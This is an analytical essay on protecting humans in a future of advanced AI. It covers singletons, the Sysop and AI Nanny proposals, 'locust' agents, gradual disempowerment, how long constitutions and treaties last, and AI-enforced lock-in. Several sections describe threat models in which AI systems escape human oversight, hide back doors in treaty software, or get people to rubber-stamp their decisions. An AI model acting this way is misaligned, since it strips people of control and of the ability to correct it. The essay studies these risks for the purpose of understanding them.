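### Changing what pays

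Bostrom thinks bans can prevent only some dangerous kinds of mind, such as AI with goals hostile to human values. Checking each copy before it runs would stop copying errors, but minds also change when they learn, add abilities or combine modules in new ways, and nobody can foresee all the results. Only a society that forbade experiment could rule them out, and he considers such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

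He prefers to change which traits succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep the valued traits. The tax needed on each outsourcer rises with the share of minds being protected. Suppose a mind that outsources everything produces 110 units a year and a mind with hobbies produces 100. If there are ten outsourcers for each hobbyist, a tax of 0.91 units on each outsourcer, under 1 per cent of its output, gives each hobbyist 9.1 units, and both end up with about 109. If there are ten hobbyists for each outsourcer, the tax has to be about 9.1 units, nearly the whole advantage of outsourcing.

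Unlike a ban, the tax lets outsourcing continue where it is most useful. Bostrom does not want to eliminate the other agents, since people benefit from many species that share none of their interests.

If people value such lives, they could presumably pay for them without a tax. Bostrom gives three reasons why a market might still fail. First, the more productive agents might rob the others, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Second, they would probably be first to claim unowned resources in space. Third, the hobbyists' values may gradually change. If one in a thousand hobbyists lost interest in everything except growth each year, and nobody changed in the other direction, only about 37 per cent of the hobbyists would remain after a thousand years.

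His third reason is free riding. A million people may want joking, dancing minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. This argument is convincing when people want a way of life to outlast them, but it matters less when they are trying to protect themselves, because they benefit from what they spend.

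### Two powers and one holdout

Any government could try these taxes at home. Bostrom's reason for wanting a singleton is that competition would then continue between governments. Suppose two equal powers grow at the same rate until one gives up 2 percentage points of growth a year to protect its people. With continuous compounding,

protecting power's share after t years = 1 / (1 + e^(0.02t)).

After 200 years, a power that protects its people holds about 2 per cent of total wealth. Agreement among most powers would only delay this result. If nineteen of twenty equal powers protect their people, the one that doesn't eventually holds most of the world's wealth.

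| Years | Share of the protecting power, with one rival | Share of a lone holdout among twenty powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 27% | 13% |
| 100 | 12% | 28% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 74% |

The effect depends only on the gap in growth rates multiplied by time, so a gap of 20 percentage points would have the same effect in 20 years as a gap of 2 points in 200. The protecting power might also foresee that a rival would force it to drop its protections, and drop them long before that happened.

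A singleton would lose the same amount of output. After 200 years its economy would be about one fifty-fifth of the size it could have reached, but no rival would exist to take advantage of that.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the spread of farming as an example of competition deciding how people live. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they usually won when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though hardly anyone would have chosen this for humanity. Assadi sees three ways to avoid another such outcome: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If each had a 70 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance that all three fail would be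 about 34 per cent.

Bostrom considered the possibility that war would produce a singleton anyway. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and some of the agents he wanted to protect could negotiate a place in the winning one. Its members could never turn on one another, so the survivors would be safe. He preferred to reach the same arrangement without the war. He also warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime worldwide and permanent.

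### An operating system, a nanny and a treaty

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine or an alliance. Bostrom allows for a shared moral code, if it were strong enough to enforce itself. A singleton could do very little, stepping in only when some development threatened its basic rules.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a benevolent superintelligence that would act as an operating system for the Solar System. A computer's operating system lets programs run but stops one from overwriting another's memory. Similarly, under the "Sysop Scenario", people could do what they liked with their own matter, but an attempt to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail.

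Everyone alive at the start would be offered an equal share of the Solar System, whatever their wealth. In 2001 that was about one part in six billion. Each share would have more mass than Vesta, the second-largest asteroid, though nearly all of it would be inside the Sun. Anyone who wanted to create another person, or a copy of themselves, would first have to give the newcomer enough resources to live on. This rule would prevent the bankruptcy that Bostrom predicted for a state that promised copies an income.

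Yudkowsky compared this with a world in which every superintelligence governs its own territory. He argued that if attack is easier than defence, a single aggressor can take everything, and a world that keeps creating superintelligences will eventually create an aggressor. If defence is easier, a cruel ruler can create and torture minds, and nobody can intervene. He therefore favoured a single authority in either case, but said he would no longer have a reason to if someone showed that neither problem existed or that the Sysop would not help.

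The whole scheme depends on the superintelligence being benevolent, and Yudkowsky has since come to favour a halt to frontier AI development instead.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, also thought nobody knew how to build one, and proposed a temporary guardian instead. His "AI Nanny" would exceed people in intelligence about as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and preventing any technology that could stop it from doing its job. It would strongly resist changing its own goals or quickly making itself smarter, and would avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which people would have had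 time to design well.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, and that small groups can do more and more damage with it while people become less able to keep watch. He also argues that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that a permanent restriction on technology would be undesirable. He admits that the idea of a nanny is "odious" and compares it to government, which he also dislikes but thinks necessary. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after switching the nanny on.

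The claim that a nanny would be easier to build is the most doubtful. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. The rule about majorities supports their view, because to follow it the machine would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of, and would need the goal of getting the answer right. The handover is another weakness, because only the nanny could enforce it. Goertzel suggests people could relaunch the nanny if they still had no good successor after two centuries. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence for ever.

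A treaty would leave existing governments in place. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system without an outside authority. Governments that agreed to limit their machines would find policing harder, because they may not be able to see what runs in a rival's data centre, whereas a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place.

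Assadi discusses a proposal, first made for environmental treaties, that each country deposit a large sum and lose it if it cheats. Here the deposits would have to be enormous. If a power with a $30 trillion economy cheated for five years and gained 2 extra percentage points of growth each year, its annual output would end up about $3 trillion higher than otherwise. It might keep that lead for good, so losing a deposit of several trillion dollars would cost it only a few years' gains. Whoever held the deposits would also have to keep them safe from the most powerful governments on Earth, and anyone able to do that would already be close to a singleton.

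The powers might instead build a treaty bot together, but a 2015 programming contest shows how well one side could hide a back door in it. Contestants had to write warhead-inspection software that cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons it kept. With a treaty bot, governments would have to trust a much longer program, possibly written by machines cleverer than their inspectors.

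### Whether the winners deserve to win

Bostrom argues against the crudest version of the view that more capable successors should be allowed to take over. He imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

This example does not refute the view of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. According to Goertzel, de Garis thinks machines will probably make humanity obsolete and encourages people to regard this as desirable. De Garis contrasts "Terrans", who put humanity's survival above everything else, with "Cosmists", who ask why anyone should regret humanity's disappearance if its successors are more intelligent and creative than people, and perhaps more conscious, ethical and loving too.

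Germs have none of the qualities that Cosmists admire. The mindless outsourcers are a more serious problem for Cosmists, because competition could produce successors that are brilliant but feel nothing. Cosmists who care about consciousness and love therefore have nearly as much reason as Bostrom to want some control over which machines win, though they would still disagree with him about whether the people alive now have a claim to survive.

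### Copying the winner's strategy

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values would lose to others even if AIs served them faithfully. He was fairly hopeful about arms races and similar contests that leave everyone worse off, because all sides would gain by agreeing to stop. He worried more about contests where one side doesn't want to stop.

Optimists rely on the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term the researcher Paul Christiano brought into the debate about AI. Suppose one agent wants to fill the world with paperclips and another wants to fill it with happy people. Both need resources first, and the second can get them by copying everything the first does, then use them differently at the end. By this reasoning, the protecting power in the earlier example should grow at full speed for 200 years, keep its half, and then look after its people.

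But its people would be long dead. Living people need food and safety every year, and Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail human bodies as one way the assumption could fail. Good agents might also refuse to lie or steal. And an agent that cares whether its successors share its values has to check them carefully, while a careless rival can send out copies immediately.

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent that values only growth, which he calls a "locust", though he later regretted making such beings sound like pests. It might burn up most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which would save about ten years on a thousand-year journey. The paperclip maker would join an agreement against this, because it wants the galaxies for paperclips. The locust would gain nothing from the agreement, because it only wants to consume resources and move on.

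Nobody knows whether agents that enjoy growth for its own sake will exist, and Carlsmith conceded that it is slightly unfair to pick the most awkward opponent imaginable. But agents could acquire this trait later. If those that do fare slightly better than the rest, competition will favour them generation after generation.

Stopping locusts would take an authority that could forbid people from creating certain minds and perhaps limit reproduction, weapons or travel into space. Carlsmith compared it to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Such an authority might become totalitarian. It might also resemble a guild that keeps out newcomers while its own work gets worse, so that learning and experiment gradually stop. People who ask for more control usually picture the best version of it, but they may get a worse one. Carlsmith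 still concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to stop locusts.

### Competition as a source of values

Carlsmith allowed that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because the locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. In December 2025 Millidge went further and argued that competition itself could produce values that people would recognise.

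Millidge noted that many species of plankton coexist, instead of one taking over, even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. Human values also came out of competition, he pointed out. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, so it was useful to feel affection, which holds allies together, and anger, which deters cheating. AIs could cooperate even better than people, because they may be able to share thoughts directly and never forget who cheated them.

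Millidge said cooperation depends on conditions such as the parties having roughly equal power and expecting to meet again. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal, a cheat gains 5 from an honest partner, and two cheats gain 1 each. If a cheated partner never trusts the cheat again, honesty gains more than cheating whenever the chance of another deal is above one half. But if one party is so strong that it can take 5 every time and the other cannot refuse, the stronger party always gains more by cheating. People facing much faster machines could easily be the party that cannot refuse.

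Readers of the talk raised this objection using the example of animals. Humans evolved kindness towards other humans of similar power, and their treatment of other species is not encouraging. One reader compared cooperating machines to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements although nobody values a company for its own sake. Another distinguished friendship from alliance. An ally who cooperates for the benefits will stop when they end, and a clever machine would notice that moment sooner than a person. Evolution might also have solved the problem of cooperation in many other ways, with results very unlike human feeling.

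Millidge accepted much of this, including that competition does not reliably produce goodness and that cooperation among machines need not include people. He also thought that cooperating AIs might merge into larger and larger minds until only one was left, an unplanned singleton. His argument is a good reason to doubt that competition must end in a dead world of identical machines. It gives much less reason to expect unaided humans to survive, because a lively and varied world could exist without them.

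### Growth and defence

The case for a single authority assumes that protecting people slows a power's growth every year. If protection instead lowers output once, by 2 per cent, and leaves the growth rate unchanged, the protecting power in the earlier example keeps 49.5 per cent of the total for ever. Reserving votes and jury trials for people might lower output by only about that much.

Supporting people costs more, but a power that does so can still keep a substantial share of total wealth. Suppose both powers start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year on it, and one spends a fixed amount on its people each year, equal to 2 per cent of its initial wealth. This lowers its growth by 2 percentage points at first, but by less and less as it gets richer. Its share of their combined wealth levels off at 37.5 per cent. The share falls towards zero only if spending keeps pace with wealth,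 either because people expect to live better as the economy grows or because land and energy become more expensive. People who would be content with a fixed standard of comfort therefore have much less need of a singleton than people who want to keep up.

Assadi notes that countries today can keep some inefficient policies without being overrun by their rivals. Many, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But he suspects that competition is unusually weak at present, because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for the best-adapted institutions to win. Carlsmith similarly warned against relying on the success of liberal societies, because about a century of evidence is too little to judge how they would fare against every kind of society that might one day compete with them.

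A power whose share of wealth keeps shrinking could still survive if defence were cheap enough compared with attack. In the original example, its rival is about 55 times richer after 200 years and about 400 times richer after 300. If both spend the same fraction of their wealth on weapons, the smaller power is safe only if a successful attack costs more than 55 times as much as the defence at year 200, and more than 400 times as much at year 300. The power whose share settles at 37.5 per cent faces a rival only 1.7 times richer, so it would need only a modest cost advantage for defence.

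Assadi's example of a strong advantage for defence is the Andaman Islands, whose hunter-gatherers were safe from farmers until ships could reach them. Distance might protect people in space in the same way, because an attacker would have to send forces a very long way to fight a defender already there. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence would have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would then reduce the future's value by about a fifth on average. But strong defences would protect only those who already had territory, and would not help the victims of the cruel ruler in Yudkowsky's example.

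## Whether the protections would last

Property law, endowments, reserved decisions and a world authority would need someone to enforce them long after people had stopped being useful. Machines might seize everything by force, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower failure in which markets, governments and culture gradually stop responding to people, without any attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. That test is hard to meet, because people have sometimes recovered rights more than a century after losing them.

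### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also run on human work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative even when nobody is steering. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

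Competition pushes companies to drop human checks on their machines, and expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will take over accountancy within six years, fewer will train as accountants, and firms that can't find any will automate sooner, even if the forecast was wrong. Consumers also lose influence over companies as people account for a smaller share of sales. If a third of a firm's human customers boycott it, the firm loses 23 per cent of its sales when people account for 70 per cent of sales, but less than 2 per cent when they account for 5 per cent.

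The trouble could begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. These teams may win because they are faster, even if their human members have let the AI's judgement replace their own. Important work could then gradually stop reflecting what people value, even though a person still signs off on it.

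Kulveit and colleagues see culture as a competition between ideas that need hosts. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, adopts a similar character after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading, so the case shows that machines can easily pick up a cultural pattern but gives little evidence that they can sustain one by themselves.

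States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Drones would have followed the order unless someone had designed them to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict protests and stop them early, and that laws written by machines might become too complicated for citizens to follow without a machine's help.

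### Whether the losses feed on each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can harm one another as easily as they can help. A healthy state might correct a failing economy, and a healthy culture might correct the state, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Correcting a failure in one area can also move the problem to another. If a government replaces lost wages with payments, people come to rely on the state for income when it no longer depends on their taxes.

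*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of the spiral because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, a claim that is much more disputed than the paper suggests. When researchers altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of users for three months around the 2020 US election, the users' political attitudes barely changed.

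A small model shows how much depends on whether these systems damage or repair one another. Suppose people's influence over the economy, the state and culture starts at 100 points each, and each would lose 1 point a year by itself. Suppose also that each point lost, on average, in the other two adds 0.05 points to the yearly loss. Then

points lost after t years = 20 × (e^(0.05t) − 1),

and people have no influence left after about 36 years instead of 100. If each point lost elsewhere instead prompts a repair of 0.05 points a year, the loss levels off at 20 points and people keep most of their influence for good. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to fear the first case, but nobody has measured the size of these effects, or even whether they do more harm than good overall.

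### States that live on oil

Governments that depend on oil revenue are the closest we have to a test of what happens when a state stops needing its people's work. In The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI will give every government the same incentives. Parents may insist on human teachers, they write, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to pump it.

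Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Between 1995 and 2014 Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan had spent his first years in power fighting rebels in the province of Dhofar. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

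The statistical evidence is also mixed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic avoided the damage. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier history and found no general tendency for oil to prevent democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appears only after about 1980, once governments had taken the profits from foreign oil companies. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, Frankel (2026) rejects a different version of the curse, in which oil and gas crowd out manufacturing. His examples, which include Norway, have little bearing on whether governments neglect their citizens.

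Norway is the best evidence that a state can still serve its people after receiving a fortune that did not depend on their work. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for more than sixty years before it found oil, so its example is encouraging mainly for countries that already have such institutions when machines take over the work.

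Norway's government also still depends on its citizens. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of its revenue, and much of the rest comes from people who work and shop. Norwegians also staff the ministries, the courts and the army. No democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens to fund and staff its government, so we don't know how one would treat them if it did.

### What voters and their machines could do

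Retired people are a strong counterexample to the idea that governments look after only the people whose work they need. Rich democracies spend roughly 8 per cent of national income on pensions. If machines did all the work, nearly every voter would be in the same position as retired people, and a majority could vote to tax machines, limit them or give itself an income. But some of the support for pensions comes from workers, whom the state still needs.

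The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doubts that governments listen to people because of their taxes. He thinks people's influence rests on what they could do if a government ignored them, such as rebel or stop working. If he is right, a vote against the interests of those who run the machines would succeed only if somebody with power still chose to obey it. Officials and judges often obey votes out of habit and conviction. These could last for decades after strikes stopped being a threat, but it is harder to say whether they would last once those officials and judges were gone.

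According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen has objected to Kulveit and colleagues' work, arguing that people will own the AIs. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their AIs act alone because an AI that waits for instructions loses to one that doesn't. Owners could still set the goals and collect the profits, as shareholders do now in companies they never visit. Mowshowitz's reply is stronger where competition is so fierce that paying out profits would make a company fall behind its competitors.

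Aligned AI could also help people keep watch. A citizen's AI could read every bill, compare it with what the citizen wants and warn of hidden clauses. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals. A company might set 10,000 agents to work on a tax law, but a million citizens who each contributed an hour of an agent's time could match 100 hours of work by all 10,000. Such delegates would largely solve the problem of people reading too slowly. But they would not give people anything to withhold, and one company might supply the AI on both sides.

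Drago and Laine want to preserve people's bargaining power by building tools that keep them useful for longer. They think institutional solutions alone will be unstable, because the incentives to undo them grow while people are still setting them up. But they accept that fewer and fewer people will be able to compete with machines, so their plan is meant to give people time to spread ownership and control. People might get that time even without these tools. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while some important work still needed people, governments would still need them too.

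### How long constitutions last

Most of the protections would be laws, and many of their supporters would want them in a constitution. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. The Dominican Republic had gone through 29.

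Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as the main danger. A president who wants more power than the constitution allows weighs the gain against the chance that others will resist. Someone who resists alone is worse off than someone who gives in, so people have to agree on what counts as a breach and expect others to join them. A written constitution helps by giving everyone the same limits to watch. People living under laws that only machines could follow might not notice a breach, and might be unable to punish it if they did.

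An average life of 19 years, the figure in Nardi's *Book Review* of the three scholars' later book, allows a simple estimate. If the risk of ending is the same every year,

chance of lasting t years = e^(−t / average life).

If constitutions last 19 years on average and face a constant risk of ending, the chance that one lasts a century is e^(−100/19), or about 0.5 per cent. According to a summary of the book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. That makes 19 the median rather than the mean, and raises the chance of lasting a century to 2.6 per cent. The publisher's description gives nine years instead of 19, which would lower the chance to about 0.05 per cent.

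| Assumption | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|
| Average life of 19 years, constant risk | 0.5% |
| Half end within 19 years, constant risk | 2.6% |
| Average life of 43 years, constant risk | 10% |
| Risk peaks at 2.7% a year, then falls to 2% and stays there | about 12% |

Constant risk is a doubtful assumption, partly because constitutions change as they age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's finding that the yearly risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 when a constitution is 15 years old and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. The last row of the table is based on these figures, but they are hard to reconcile with half of all constitutions ending within 19 years. That would require an average yearly risk of about 36 in 1,000, so 12 per cent is probably too high for constitutions in general.

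Constitutions also last much longer in some countries than in others. The law lecturer Brian Christopher Jones found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada had lasted 43 years on average. According to an early draft of the 2007 paper, the typical African constitution lasted less than ten years. For the same average lifespan, a mix of strong and weak constitutions means more of them reach old age. If half last 5 years on average and half last 33, the overall average is still 19, but about 2.4 per cent survive a century, nearly five times as many as if all faced the same constant risk. Risks also come in bursts, since countries often write new constitutions after a war or a revolution.

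A protection can outlast the constitution that contains it. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1789, but Napoleon's civil code of 1804 is still in force, and most French families kept their property through all the changes. A country can also break a promise without changing its constitution, as the United States did when it removed the Cherokees. Elkins and colleagues' figures are therefore a rough guide to how often a country rewrites its basic rules, and a poorer guide to how often it breaks a particular promise.

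### If politics speeds up

All these lifespans come from politics at human speed. If machines negotiated, campaigned and plotted ten times as fast, a calendar year might contain as many political crises as ten years do now. A constitution with an average life of 19 years would then last 1.9 years on average. Even one with only a 2 per cent risk of ending each year at human speed would have about one chance in 500 million of lasting a century.

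Some dangers, such as droughts or an heir who turns out worse than the parent, would not speed up. If half of today's risk came from events that became ten times as frequent and the other half stayed the same, the total risk would be 5.5 times as high and the average constitution would last about three and a half years. Courts and voters with machine help could also react faster. But a protection that relied on people noticing a breach and organising against it would be in serious danger of failing, because people would still do both at their old speed.

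### Treaties and endowments

Treaties with indigenous nations are a closer precedent than constitutions, because one side kept growing stronger after signing. The United States ratified about 370 such treaties between 1778 and 1871. In 1868 it promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there six years later, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break such treaties on its own authority. The promises mostly failed when the land became valuable or settlers wanted it. This suggests that machines would be most likely to break a promise about whatever they had just learned to use.

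Some broken treaties later recovered their force. In the 1850s, tribes around Puget Sound gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish in their usual places. Washington State restricted their fishing for generations, until a federal judge ruled in 1974 that the treaties entitled them to up to half of the catch. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In both cases the tribes still existed, had kept the texts of their treaties and could find a court willing to consider them. People who had lost influence to machines would need the same things to recover it, including a court that could make the stronger side obey.

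Tribal land also shows how an endowment can disappear through legal sales. From 1887 Congress divided reservations into family plots and sold much of the rest to settlers. Many families later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. By 1934 tribal holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

Endowments in Europe have a mixed record. Henry VIII closed some 800 monasteries and other religious houses between 1536 and 1540, starting with those whose income was below £200 a year. He let the Oxford and Cambridge colleges keep their land, partly because they trained the clergy and lawyers he employed. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well. But an endowment can survive without being useful to those in power. The Fuggerei, a housing estate that the banker Jakob Fugger founded for the poor of Augsburg in 1521, still charges a yearly rent of less than one euro.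 It survived the German inflation of 1923, which ruined many charities that held bonds, because it owned forests and buildings. The endowments that failed have mostly left no trace, so a list of famous old foundations makes endowments look safer than they are.

A government can also leave the fund alone and cut what it pays out. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests the state's oil money, and the state constitution protects its capital. In 2016 the governor responded to a budget shortfall by cutting each resident's yearly dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court allowed the cut because the constitution did not guarantee the dividend.

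### Institutions that machines could preserve

Advanced AI might make institutions far more durable than any of these. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider why institutions have always changed. Founders die, their successors read the rules differently, officials pursue their own aims, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow them. An AI could hold a detailed record of the founders' aims, or even an emulation of a founder's mind, and judge new cases by it. Other AIs with the same aims could do the work of officials and soldiers without ageing or changing sides. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

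Storage is the easiest part to check. Suppose each copy of the founding instructions has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted each year. A single copy has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century unchanged. If the institution keeps nine copies, compares them once a year and restores any that differ from the majority, the instructions are lost only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is about one in 80 million, provided the failures are independent.

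A flaw that all the copies share would defeat this safeguard. If the yearly chance of such a flaw were one in 1,000, the institution would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. The instructions could also stay intact and still fail. For example, a promise of "a decent living" might mean something quite different once some people have become emulations. The argument therefore depends on AI that understands the founders well and keeps their aims as it learns, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The argument is fairly convincing evidence that institutions could last for centuries, but whether they could last trillions of years depends on much that nobody can test.

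Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers it fairly likely that advanced AI will enforce institutions within the lifetimes of people alive today. For people who fear the slow drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this is the most hopeful prospect so far. An AI faithful to a charter can keep protecting people who have nothing to offer, because its loyalty does not depend on needing them.

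But the same machines could preserve a tyrant's orders as well as a bill of rights. When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. An AI pursuing Stalin's aims would have kept them in the camps. Good founders can also leave bad rules. The US constitution of 1787 required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and an AI that perfectly upheld its original aims would have kept returning them. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend. An AI guardian would remove that link, because a charter could last without adapting.

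Drago and Laine distrust any central power that promises to be temporary. They point to the Soviet state, which Marxist theory expected to wither away but which grew stronger under Stalin. To avoid becoming permanent, a charter could expire unless people renewed it. If it needed a vote every 25 years and each vote had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the charter would have about a 66 per cent chance of surviving the first four votes, but only a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving forty votes over a thousand years. People would have to give up most of the hope of permanent safety to keep the power to correct a mistake, and it isn't obvious that they should refuse that trade.

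### How each protection would fail

| Protection | Most likely failure | What people might notice | A sign to measure now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property law | Taxes, new rules and unfair bargains drain small owners | Their titles remain valid but buy less | Share of assets that AI systems control without approval |
| Endowments | Governments cut payments or change the rules in a crisis | A sudden fall in income | How often existing funds change their payout rules |
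| Reserved decisions | People approve whatever machines recommend | Very little, because the offices remain | How often reviewers catch deliberate errors |
| Single authority | A faction captures it, or it keeps a bad aim | Possibly nothing until too late | Whether emergency powers end on time |

The failure of an endowment would probably be the easiest to notice, since everyone notices a missing payment, and voters might then force a government to restore it. Reserved decisions could fail without anyone breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and Mowshowitz expects AIs to find people willing to sign for them. A single authority is the least exposed to this kind of pressure because it has no rivals, but if it failed, people would have no other country to flee to.

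Several protections are safer than one only if they can fail separately. If four protections each had a 30 per cent chance of lasting a century, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would last would be 76 per cent. If all four depended on the same government and lasted only as long as it did, the chance would still be 30 per cent. Property, pensions and jury trials all rely on national courts today, so the second case is probably closer to reality. Funds that held assets in several countries would help a little.

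Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend much less on their citizens for money. This is the most practical of the proposed signs because statistical offices already publish the figures. But a high share doesn't always lead governments to neglect their citizens, as Norway shows.

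Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much widely read or watched material people still create. Companies do not yet report most of this. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the complexity of new laws, but laws were getting longer well before AI could draft them. Data on labour's share of income are easier to obtain but might give little warning, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise until shortly before they collapse.

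Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after finding a problem. Governments could decide that in advance, for instance by passing a law that automatically raised taxes on machine wealth whenever labour's share of income fell below 50 per cent. They would have to pass it early, as with the taxes that *Position* proposes. A later parliament could still repeal the law, but would have to do so openly, when voters had just learned from the figures why they needed it.

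## Whether people under such protection would be free

Suppose a protection lasts and the machines behind it are kind. People have homes, medicine and money, and nobody tells them how to live. They are free by one common definition, because nobody interferes in their choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends a more demanding definition, under which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.

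### The kind master

The standard example is a slave whose master lets him do as he pleases. The slave chooses his trade and his friends, but he needs the master's permission for all of it, even if the master never refuses. Pettit gives a modern version, in which an employer could fire people for speaking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. The staff speak without interference only because the employer allows it.

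In Pettit's account, one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (such as by attaching a penalty), misleading the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Having this power counts as domination even if it is never used and the weaker person never learns of it. Pettit cares mainly about choices that are important to living well in a society, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. By his "eyeball test", people are secure enough in these choices when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

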